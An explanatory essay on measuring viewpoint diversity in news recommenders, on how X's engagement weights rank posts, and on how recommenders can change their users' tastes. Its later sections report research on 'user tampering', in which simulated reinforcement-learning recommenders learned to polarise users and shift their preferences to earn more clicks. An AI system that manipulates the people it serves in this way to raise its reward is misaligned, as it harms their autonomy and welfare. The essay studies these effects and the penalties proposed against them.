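The random selection scored highest on all the metrics, which exposes a weakness in the method. The metrics measure how much a feed differs from the pool, but not in which direction. Under the critical model, a feed should score high on alternative voices, but a feed that left minorities out would also diverge from the pool. The 2020 version of the activation metric had a plus or minus sign to show whether a feed was more or less emotional than the pool, but the 2024 version dropped the sign to put every metric on one scale. On scores alone, the random selection looked best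 for a critical section of a website, a conclusion that Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves rejected. Anyone who uses the metrics needs to check the direction of the difference separately.

### What newsrooms made of it

News organisations have little experience of running a recommender on such metrics. In the doctoral thesis *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) calls the proposed metrics theoretical and says their effect on what people read is still unknown, but reports how journalists reacted to them.

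Editorial, technical and business staff at Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid, took part in four two-hour workshops to design metrics for their own recommender. They wanted to know whether each list of recommendations kept the tabloid's usual mix of topics, whether hard news stayed near the top, and whether articles on niche subjects reached the readers interested in them. They cared little about balance between political parties, and one participant said giving each party equal time was "not our job". The tabloid describes itself as anti-authority, and a deliberative target would have forced a different mission on it.

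Vrijenhoek's team then built prototypes of the metrics and ran them on the newspaper's public dataset with four algorithms. Participants mostly read the charts correctly but doubted their ability to do so. "I think I'm not clever enough to interpret this," one said. Editors also wanted to know what they could change if a score was bad. Seeing a metric in use could change their minds about it. They had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, but then decided that it depended on the day. Drones, for example, were a niche subject until Russian drones appeared over Copenhagen. Accounting for this would require someone to keep a list of such topics up to date, and the participants were sure that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would do it.

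Other evaluations at the same newspaper had measured different things. A competition for recommender researchers judged entries on how well they predicted behaviour. *Algorithmic agenda-setting* (Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg, 2024) compared the recommender's choices with those of human editors in a study of the 2022 Danish general election, and found that personalised recommendations exposed readers to softer news and a narrower range of topics and political actors. The effects were small but statistically significant, and some came from changes in what people chose to read. Einarsson and colleagues warn that even small effects could matter if a system consistently gave certain kinds of politician too much exposure. The workshop metrics would not have detected such a pattern, since none of them tracked politicians.

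Public-service media have a clearer duty to offer a range of views, but their staff do not agree on what diversity means. For another part of the thesis, researchers interviewed twelve people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library between December 2022 and March 2023. They asked each person to pick five diverse items from a set of fifteen, and found no common definition. One interviewee at the broadcaster noticed that colleagues confused giving different people different programmes with showing a topic from several perspectives. A system built to give different people different programmes would increase fragmentation and might not show them more perspectives on a topic.

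The broadcaster has its own measure, a daily survey in which viewers rate programmes they have recently watched on criteria such as whether they included particular population groups or more than one perspective. The ratings feed into a "public value score", which the recommender balances against a viewer's predicted interests. Software therefore doesn't have to identify viewpoints, but the survey records only the impressions of people who chose to watch. The news organisation's app resembled Helberger's divided page. It opened on a front page chosen by editors, who could switch the recommender off at any time, and the team was developing personal recommendations to show readers important news they had missed.

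*D-RDW* (2025) describes a recommender that assembles its lists to match a newsroom's target mix. In tests on Ekstra Bladet data, its lists were among those that diverged most in which political parties they mentioned. Whether that counts as success again depends on the target.

### Exposure without argument

Even if Tom's feed reached a perfect 50/50 split, he might scroll past the five articles he disagrees with, or open one only to mock it. RADio describes what a system recommends, not what people do with it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their metrics do not capture how far recommendations lead users to contest one another's views. Deliberation requires people to give reasons, answer objections and sometimes change their minds. A ranking can supply material for that, but the arguing happens in comment threads, at council meetings, over dinner or in AI-mediated discussions.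 Bridging-based ranking, which favours items valued by people who usually disagree, at least takes account of readers' reactions, though people can approve of the same article without deliberating.

The evidence that diverse exposure makes people better citizens is thin. Vrijenhoek reports an experiment by Mattis and colleagues that varied the presence of alternative voices in the news. It found at best small effects on support for goals such as tolerance and political participation. The researchers had trouble defining an alternative voice, so the small effects may partly reflect a poor measure. Longer exposure might also have larger effects. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) called on researchers and regulators to work with companies to test the long-term effects. Outside researchers also lack suitable data, because none of the main public news datasets covers the weeks around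 a national election.

The measurements use crude proxies. In the Microsoft News test, software estimated viewpoints by counting the politicians and parties that articles mentioned, so a party counted the same whether an article explained its policy or ridiculed its leader. The software also classed a named person as a minority voice if it could not match them to a Wikipedia page, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues admitted was greatly oversimplified. That rule would count an obscure local landlord as a minority voice but not a famous campaigner for disabled people.

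A recommender also cannot offer more variety than the pool it draws from. If a newsroom publishes nine articles for the closure and one against, a feed with the same split scores a perfect 0 when the target is proportional to that pool. The score means that the ranking added no bias of its own, but Tom still gets a one-sided account.

Exposure is worth measuring because citizens cannot weigh arguments that never reach them. But exposure metrics are better at detecting missing arguments than at showing that citizens are deliberating.

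### Who chooses the model

Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no model is inherently better than another, and that media organisations should choose one that suits their mission. That is reasonable for a newspaper with competitors, because a reader who dislikes a campaigning paper can switch to a sober one, and a country may well be better off with both.

The argument is weaker for a platform where much of the population gets its news. Proportional representation gives established parties most of the attention, while inverse representation gives most of it to fringe parties. Parties that lose out could fairly ask who gave the company the right to decide. Ranking by engagement raises the same question because it also divides attention between parties, even though no one has to defend the division.

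Platforms also have a harder time saying what a feed should be compared with. A newspaper controls its pool of articles, but a social feed draws on whatever users post. If opponents of the school closure post ten times as often as supporters, a feed that matches the mix of posts will misrepresent opinion in the town. Platforms also often use "diversity" to mean something other than a mix of political views. According to Tech Policy Press' *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it*, TikTok varies its recommendations partly to break up clusters of videos that are harmless individually but may be a problem together, and Spotify wants to spread listening to less popular artists. Outsiders often lack good data on who sees what, so they cannot easily calculate the political mix.

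Letting a government set the share of each viewpoint would be worse, because it would give those in power a say over how much voters hear from their opponents. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks* describes a 2022 panel at which the researcher Jonathan Stray proposed consulting "mini-publics", groups of citizens whose views would determine legitimate policies for recommenders. Such a group would have a better claim to decide than a product team or a minister. But if its members decided by discussion, the procedure would already favour the deliberative model.

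The list of models is also open to dispute. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories, which aim to resolve political conflict rationally, and neglects agonism, a tradition that treats conflict as a lasting part of democracy. The critical model is partly agonistic, since people are meant to see their opponents as adversaries rather than enemies. But an agonist would also expect the choice of target to stay open to challenge.

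People can challenge a target only if they know what it is. Helberger finds a reason for openness in each of her three main models: it lets users make their own choices, lets the community hold the media to account, and keeps readers from mistaking a selection for the full range of opinion. A company could publish its comparison distribution, its target and its scores without releasing any code. Vrijenhoek argues that having to define a metric makes an organisation say exactly what it cares about, but warns that the flexibility in defining metrics also lets a company pick ones that suit it. A feed that scores well on topic variety, for instance, may still mention only one party.

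## How ranking by predicted engagement departs from what users endorse

Most large social feeds rank content by predicted engagement. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences, so it serves users well only where those preferences match what users would endorse on reflection.

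Twitter, now X, was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, soon after it released its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk promised to keep the code current, but according to Social Media Today, the company never updated it. X started over with a new release in January 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on 13 August. Pensler writes in *Auf GitHub* that X wants outsiders to audit and criticise the code.

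### From candidates to a feed

Suppose Marta opens X, intending to spend ten minutes on election news. X's May documentation (X, 2026) describes the ranking steps, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the August code, provides most of the numbers.

1. The system looks up what Marta has recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts she follows.
2. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows. To find others, the system represents Marta and each post as lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers.
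3. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts or with keywords she has muted.
4. A model adapted from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, estimates the probability that Marta will take each of many actions on each post. These include liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post.
5. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
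6. It adjusts the scores, sorts the posts and keeps the top 50.
7. It checks these for spam, violence and other problems, and shows Marta 35.

Other recommenders use a similar funnel, which typically narrows about a billion items to roughly a thousand candidates and then to about ten on the screen, according to lecture slides from CAIML (2026). Marta's past engagement affects the result well before scoring, because the system also uses it to find posts from people she does not follow. If she has never reacted to anything about her town council, a good post about the council from one of those people may never become a candidate.

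### How the score works

A post's score is the sum, over all the actions a user might take, of each action's weight times its probability. Suppose a simple platform weights a like at 1 and a reply at 15, and must choose which of two posts to show Marta first. Post A is a candidate's insult to an opponent, and she has a 5% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying. Post B explains what each party would do about schools, and she has a 20% chance of liking it and a 0.5% chance of replying.

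Score of A = 1 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.35

Score of B = 1 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.005 = 0.275

Marta is four times as likely to like the explanation, but the insult goes on top.

The company sets the weights, and changing them can change which post wins even when Marta's predicted behaviour stays the same. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, and the insult would have won easily. In August 2026 the weights were 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, which would give both posts a score of 0.125. By early December X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the newest code by a user named Mick. If the basic weight of a reply is still 5, the explanation now wins by 0.167 to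 0.135.

X also adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post when Marta and its author follow each other. If the insult came from such an account, it would again rank higher, with a score of about 0.435.

The formula multiplies each weight by a prediction about one viewer and does not count what other people have done. A report has a weight of −234, which is 468 times the size of a like's weight in August, but this does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim that circulated. Reports are rare, so the weight has to be large to have any effect. If a viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, that lowers its score by 0.0234, about as much as a 4.7% chance of a like raised it in August.

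Negative weights let the score reflect some of what users dislike, but none of the actions in X's documentation shows whether a user is glad the next day to have seen a post. A predicted reply adds the same amount to the score whether the user would thank the author or insult him. Copying a link had a weight of 20 in August, whether the user wanted to recommend the post or mock it.

Time spent on a post is even more ambiguous. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the fact that the 2023 formula did not appear to predict whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. He thought that ranking by such pauses would promote things people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 weights include 0.004 for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post.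 Taken at face value, 25 predicted seconds add as much to a post's score as a 20% chance of a like.

Some of the later adjustments correct for the model scoring each post separately. If one author has several candidate posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% for any further posts. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. Another step holds back posts that closely resemble each other. These adjustments make Marta's feed more varied, but that doesn't mean she approves of what it shows.

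Published code has limits as evidence. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that Twitter could not release its trained models without compromising users' privacy, so outsiders could not run them to find out why a particular tweet reached a particular person. X has since released a small trained model that lets outsiders run the whole process, but it is not the full model that ranks Marta's feed. Nobody can tell from a list of weights whether users want what the ranking gives them.

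### When longer sessions are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how users' engagement can diverge from the value they get. It begins with a guest at a party who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who judges by behaviour will refill the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

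In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and either can keep her on the platform. After each item, there is a probability *p* that it appealed to the impulsive self, in which case she moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. That self gets an average value *v* from each item while she is still interested, and after each item she remains interested with probability *q*. *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she opens the app, then on average:

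Items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Value of the session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both lines, the first term covers the part of the session she would choose on reflection. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when each item gives her nothing she values and makes her worse off by *W*, but she cannot leave until one fails to appeal to her impulses.

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8 for Marta's video app. If the company changes only how hard its clips are to resist, the results are as follows.

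| Chance that a clip appeals to the impulsive self (*p*) | Average clips watched | Value of the session to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row a session would be worth −1.5, so Marta's reflective self does not open the app. Viewing peaks just before that, at 15 clips, when a session is worth zero to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that viewing always peaks at this point when *p* is the only thing that changes. The company sees engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quits, a familiar pattern among heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

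A long session can also be a good one. If the clips had no impulsive appeal but held Marta's considered interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.93, she would again watch 14 on average, and the session would be worth 28 to her. A company that measures only session length cannot distinguish this session from the one worth 1.

Impulsive appeal is not always bad, since gripping clips are often better. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, from 3 to a maximum of 3.8. The value of a session then rises at first, from 10 to a peak of 11 when *p* is 0.5 and Marta watches six clips. But engagement keeps rising until she watches about 19 clips and gets nothing from them. A company that maximised engagement would therefore make its clips far more tempting than is best for her, but removing everything tempting would also give her less than the peak value.

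The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, and fails because it infers what they want from what they do. Replacing advertisements with subscriptions would not by itself solve this problem, although critics of social media often blame the advertising business. A charity that offered a browser extension to reorder people's feeds would make the same mistake if it could only observe their behaviour.

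The model judges Marta's welfare by her reflective self rather than her impulsive one, so an evening that she enjoyed on impulse counts for nothing. Some of Frankfurt's critics would dispute this. The model also assumes that she can predict what a session will be worth before she opens the app, and that her tastes stay fixed. Under these assumptions, engagement can rise while value falls, but finding out whether that happens on a real platform requires measurement.

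### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) reports the most direct test. The participants were 806 adult Twitter users in the United States, recruited between 11 and 27 February 2023, who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, hiding the tweets while it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. They said what emotions each tweet expressed and provoked, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan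 and hostile the author was, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

Comparing a person's ranked tweets with her chronological ones separates the effect of the ranking from her choice of whom to follow. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
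|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Users liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked very slightly more overall than those they would have seen in date order, but they wanted the political tweets it picked less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so revealed and stated preferences conflicted for political tweets.

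The drop of 0.18 is small, and many users will have wanted some of the angry tweets they got. But if a company says it personalises a feed to suit its users, the feed should at least suit them better than chronological order does, and for political tweets this feed suited them less.

The study's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the researchers looked at only one moment. People also tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so earlier rankings partly determined even the chronological tweets. Participants might have misjudged an author's tone, although the AI model GPT-4 gave similar results when it rated the same tweets. X has since replaced the ranking model, so the exact figures apply to the 2023 system.

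Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, published in August. Participants completed a standard questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and the researchers compared the posts in each person's "For You" feed with those from accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers add that this affected supporters of both American parties, Democrats more than Republicans.

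A post that conflicts with someone's values may still be one they want to see, so the conflict is weaker evidence than their saying they do not want it. A committed environmentalist, for example, may well want to know what her opponents are arguing. But Epstein and colleagues explain the pattern differently: people often engage with posts because they disagree with them, and the platform treats this as a wish for more. Post A ranked higher for much the same reason.

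### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated, scored each one 1 if the person wanted such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want them, and made a new timeline from the ten with the highest scores. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so it is more tentative than the main results.

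The new timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but mainly because it cut some kinds of tweets more than others. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the political side opposite the reader's. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading Twitter's timeline.

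If Marta says she does not want to see her political opponents' tweets, a feed that follows her answer will show her fewer of their arguments, which is a loss under the deliberative model of democracy.

Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. One explanation is that many people disapprove of their own racial or religious bias when they think about it, but stand by their political preferences.

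The trade-off may not be as bad as it looks. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The three-level rating also produced many ties, which the new timeline broke at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, hostility to the other side fell sharply, and users did not see more from their own side. Apparently many users were equally willing to see milder tweets that the engagement algorithm had not been choosing.

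### Is engagement the more honest evidence?

A defender of engagement ranking can argue that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they say in surveys. Spending an hour on an app means giving up other uses of that hour, whereas ticking a box in a survey means giving up nothing. People who tell a researcher that they want thoughtful policy analysis may be describing the reader they would like to be.

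Surveys can mislead. Participants in the Twitter audit answered the same questions about some twenty tweets, and although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, they could not rule out fatigue. Rating a tweet for a study also differs from coming across it in daily life. And when a platform surveys its own users, those who answer may not resemble those who don't.

The audit also gives the defence some support. Across all tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, which suggests that clicks are some evidence of what people value.

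The argument from cost shows only that Marta preferred the next clip to stopping at that moment, not that she would choose the same evening again. If her survey answer describes the reader she would like to be, that is a reason to take it seriously, as Frankfurt's account implies.

A better defence relies on return visits. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so repeated visits are stronger evidence of value than long sessions. But a visit shows only that Marta expects the session to be worth more than nothing. In the table above, she keeps returning for sessions worth 1 to her, when the app could have given her sessions worth 10. Outside the model, people also open apps out of habit.

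Neither behaviour nor stated preferences should be treated as conclusive. Behavioural data is plentiful and covers everyone, but it mixes approval with irritation and impulse. Stated preferences are scarce, and people sometimes give answers that flatter themselves, but these answers can distinguish a reply that Marta was glad to write from one she regrets. It seems reasonable to rely mostly on behaviour where the two agree, as they nearly did for tweets in general, and to give people's own answers more weight where they disagree, as they do on politics, on this evidence.

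### Adding surveys and other signals

A platform cannot ask every user about every post, but it can ask a few users about a few posts and train a model on their answers to predict how any user would answer about any post. It then adds that prediction as a term in the ranking score.

Suppose the simple platform predicts a 30% chance that Marta would call the insult worth seeing, and a 60% chance for the explanation. If it gives this prediction a weight of 1, the explanation ranks higher, with a score of 0.875 to the insult's 0.65. With a weight of 0.2, the insult still ranks first, by 0.41 to 0.395. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses surveys in its ranking while hardly changing the order of anybody's feed.

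X places a survey in the twelfth slot of some feeds, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. X also predicts whether a user will mark a post "not interested". That mark is closer to a stated preference than a like is, because its only purpose is to tell the system what the user wants. Mick reports that the weight of this prediction went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. The weight of a like rose faster, so a likely "not interested" counted for about 86 likely likes in August and about 79 by December.

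X also now labels posts that appear to push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the label for replies, the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts that carry it. Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this is on. If it is, X has accepted that some replies are poor evidence of interest, but the label concerns the author's tactics, so it would not catch a sincere insult.

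Researchers have proposed more thorough changes. An earlier method by Milli and other colleagues counts passive behaviour only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small amount of extra data to identify which kinds of content resemble crisps and which resemble salad. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) moves further from engagement. It uses large language models to identify the values that posts express, then reorders a user's feed by the values she says matter to her. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein, whose team has built a browser extension on the same principle, warns that such feeds could merely echo people's tastes.

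According to Milli and colleagues, platforms still rank mainly by engagement because they rarely observe users' stated preferences.

### Objectives other than engagement

A company might also want things other than engagement from a ranking. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) compare platforms with a benchmark of independent advice and list fifteen other objectives that can lead recommendations to depart from it. They sort these objectives into three groups, paraphrased here.

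| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Gains now | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; selling prominence; creating space for advertisements; learning users' preferences |
| Gains later | Keeping users engaged and returning; shaping how they perceive options; steering demand to suit operations; making them depend on the company's wider range of services; protecting the platform's position as a gateway |
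| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuading users on behalf of others; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; keeping the platform safe and sound |

Some of these take a feed further from what its users endorse, while others bring it closer or protect people who don't use it. Engagement is among the later gains because attention has to be turned into money somehow. Ideological influence matters most in an election, and it need not show up in engagement figures. An owner who wanted to help one party could give up some clicks to do so.

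X's code shows traces of several objectives. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, which helped sell subscriptions whether or not readers wanted those tweets. In the August 2026 version, a step after ranking can move ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable material. Another rule removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law.

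A rule's purpose is often harder to identify than its effect. X sometimes lifts a post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place in a feed. X may do this to give newcomers a fair chance, to keep them posting, or to learn more about what Marta likes. Franck and Peitz point out that users often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid for it, or because it benefits the platform. Marta can see from the published weights what X rewards, but she would need the company's internal records to find out why X chose those weights.

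## How a recommender changes the person it learns from

X's weights determine one ranking for Marta as she is today. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also assumes that her tastes stay fixed. But she opens her apps most evenings, and what she watches on Monday may affect what she wants on Friday.

A recommender and its user form a feedback loop:

1. The system shows Marta some items.
2. She clicks, watches, skips or leaves.
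3. The system uses her reactions to update its predictions about her.
4. Her interests may move as well, because of what she has just seen.

By the next round, the model has changed and Marta may have changed slightly too. On accounts like Dworkin's, autonomy depends partly on how a person came by her motives, which is why the last step matters.

### Changed tastes and narrowed choices

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the recommender's choices have caused. It differs from a narrowing of what the user sees. Suppose Marta skips two gardening videos and the app stops showing her any. Her feed has narrowed, but her taste is the same if she would still watch one as readily as before. A preference shift has also occurred if months of seeing politicians shout at each other in her feed have made gardening seem dull to her. In principle, a researcher could tell whether her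 taste has changed by offering her the full range of videos again and seeing what she picks.

If Marta clicks on more and more shouting matches, the company cannot tell from its logs why. The recommender may have discovered a taste she always had, given her that taste, or stopped offering her anything else. An upcoming election may also have increased her interest.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) defines an echo chamber as repeated exposure strengthening or weakening a person's interest, and a filter bubble as the system selecting limited content. Other writers use both terms more loosely.

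### A system that plans ahead

Suppose an app shows Marta one video at a time, either an election explainer or a shouting match. She clicks on any explainer with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first shouting match she is shown with probability 0.3, but seeing it raises the probability to 0.9 for all later ones. Real tastes rarely change this fast, but the sudden jump simplifies the arithmetic.

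Ten explainers bring 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks. Ten shouting matches bring 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4.

| Videos the system plans for | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.4 |

A system that maximises only the next click shows the explainer, but one that plans even two videos ahead shows the shouting match, because that loses 0.2 of a click now and gains 0.4 on every later video. The planning system's objective doesn't include whether Marta wanted her taste to change. If topic B were opera, she might be grateful for the introduction, but the total would still be 8.4.

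Companies can use reinforcement learning to build systems that plan ahead. This method trains software by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards using it to optimise long-term engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta.

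### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines the problem. It represents the recommendation process as a causal diagram in which each recommendation affects the user's next reaction, which affects the system's reward. A recommendation can also affect the user's hidden interests, and through them her later reactions and the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can change those interests and would get more reward by doing so.

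A system that could learn to tamper may still not do so. To test for this, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare it with the system that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two systems would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real one exploits tampering. In Marta's case, the comparison system would treat shouting matches as a topic she clicks on 30% of the time, and would show her explainers. The system that plans ahead shows her shouting matches, so it exploits tampering.

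They then tested whether an algorithm would find such a strategy by itself. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Whenever a left- or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on her own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

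With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing articles to collect clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with users who were not part of the training.

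The tampering earned the system little extra reward. A crude strategy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar amount. A company might lose little by ruling tampering out, at least in a setting like this one. But training repeatedly led to the tampering strategy, so a company could not rely on training to produce the harmless one.

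Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become more polarised when shown opposing views, citing research which found that such exposure on social media can increase polarisation. Their experiment shows that an algorithm can discover and use this effect if people have it, but not that people do have it or that any platform's system has learned to use it. The simulation also exposes a weakness in metrics of viewpoint diversity, because a feed that shows a left-wing user a run of right-wing articles would look like an attempt at balance even if it was polarising them.

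### Why a short horizon is not enough

Stopping the system from planning ahead solves the problem in Marta's example, but a system that maximises only the next click can still change people's interests.

Jiang and colleagues model a user as having an interest score for each item or topic. In their simulation, a score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, a score of 1 gives 73% and a score of 3 gives 95%. Each time the system shows the user an item, her score for it rises or falls slightly depending on whether she clicks. The researchers call her interest degenerate if the score eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting value.

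They proved that this happens if the system keeps showing the same item forever and a mild condition holds, which is that a score above some threshold always has a chance of rising and a score below it always has a chance of falling. Under stronger conditions, the score goes to one extreme and never comes back. No single step can be too large, and on average very high scores must rise, and very low scores must fall, by at least some minimum amount.

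Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time to a user whose interests could become extreme in this way. The recommender designed to pick the items whose scores would climb quickest pushed interests to extremes fastest. The second fastest was given the user's exact current interests and always showed her favourites, without planning ahead. Two that learned from clicks and sometimes experimented were slower, and random selection was slowest. Carroll and colleagues also found that a short-sighted recommender pushed simulated users in the same direction as one that planned ahead, though less far.

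Better predictions can therefore strengthen the feedback loop. Experimenting with unfamiliar items doesn't always help either, since it can reveal which items build interest fastest. Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. A platform with millions of uploads can easily do this for single videos, but it is harder to do for topics, because a thousand new videos about the same grievance may affect a viewer much as a thousand showings of one video would.

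The theorems rely on the researchers' assumption about how interests respond to exposure. If people get bored and drift back towards their usual tastes, their interests need not become ever more extreme.

### Estimating and penalising a shift

Carroll and colleagues propose that a company should estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. They train a model on records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. The model learns to infer each person's preferences at every step by finding the ones that best explain the next choice. The company then tests the proposed recommender on simulated users built from this model and observes how their preferences change.

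Deciding which shifts are unwelcome is harder. Carroll and colleagues score the items a person chose under the proposed recommender by how well they fit two baselines: the preferences she started with, and those she would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random. A low score is a warning that the recommender has shifted her preferences in a way that would not otherwise have happened.

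The choice of baseline can change whether Marta's shift toward shouting matches looks natural. By her starting preferences, the ten videos are worth 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks, well below the 5.0 for ten explainers, so the shift looks suspect. But a recommender that chose randomly between the two topics would probably show her a shouting match in the first few videos and change her taste anyway. By that baseline, the ten videos are worth about 7.8 clicks, and the shift looks natural. If the random recommender chose from a thousand topics instead, she would hardly ever see a shouting match, and the figure would drop back to about 3.0. So whether her new taste counts as natural depends on how many topics the random recommender chooses from.

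Neither baseline is neutral. Measured against starting preferences, every change counts as a loss, including the interest in opera, so a system that followed this baseline strictly would act to keep people as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar worry about rewarding a system for satisfying a fixed model of the user, because someone who took up politics of her own accord would keep getting a feed made for her old self. A random feed lets people change, but only in response to whatever the pool contains. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is the person as she would be if she could see all existing content and had full control over how her preferences developed, but nobody can collect data on that person.

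Asking users what they want helps when they engage with content they don't endorse, but it helps less when the recommender has changed what they want. If Marta has come to love shouting matches, she will say so in a survey. The company would have to ask whether she is glad she acquired the taste, and even that answer might reflect the change.

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who started with similar preferences. They added both scores to the ranking objective, so that a system would lose reward for moving users far from the baselines. The figures are average total scores for each system, and higher is better.

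| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with starting preferences | Fit with preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but by the end people were choosing things that would have had zero or negative value to them under either baseline. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but few companies would accept it unless they were required to.

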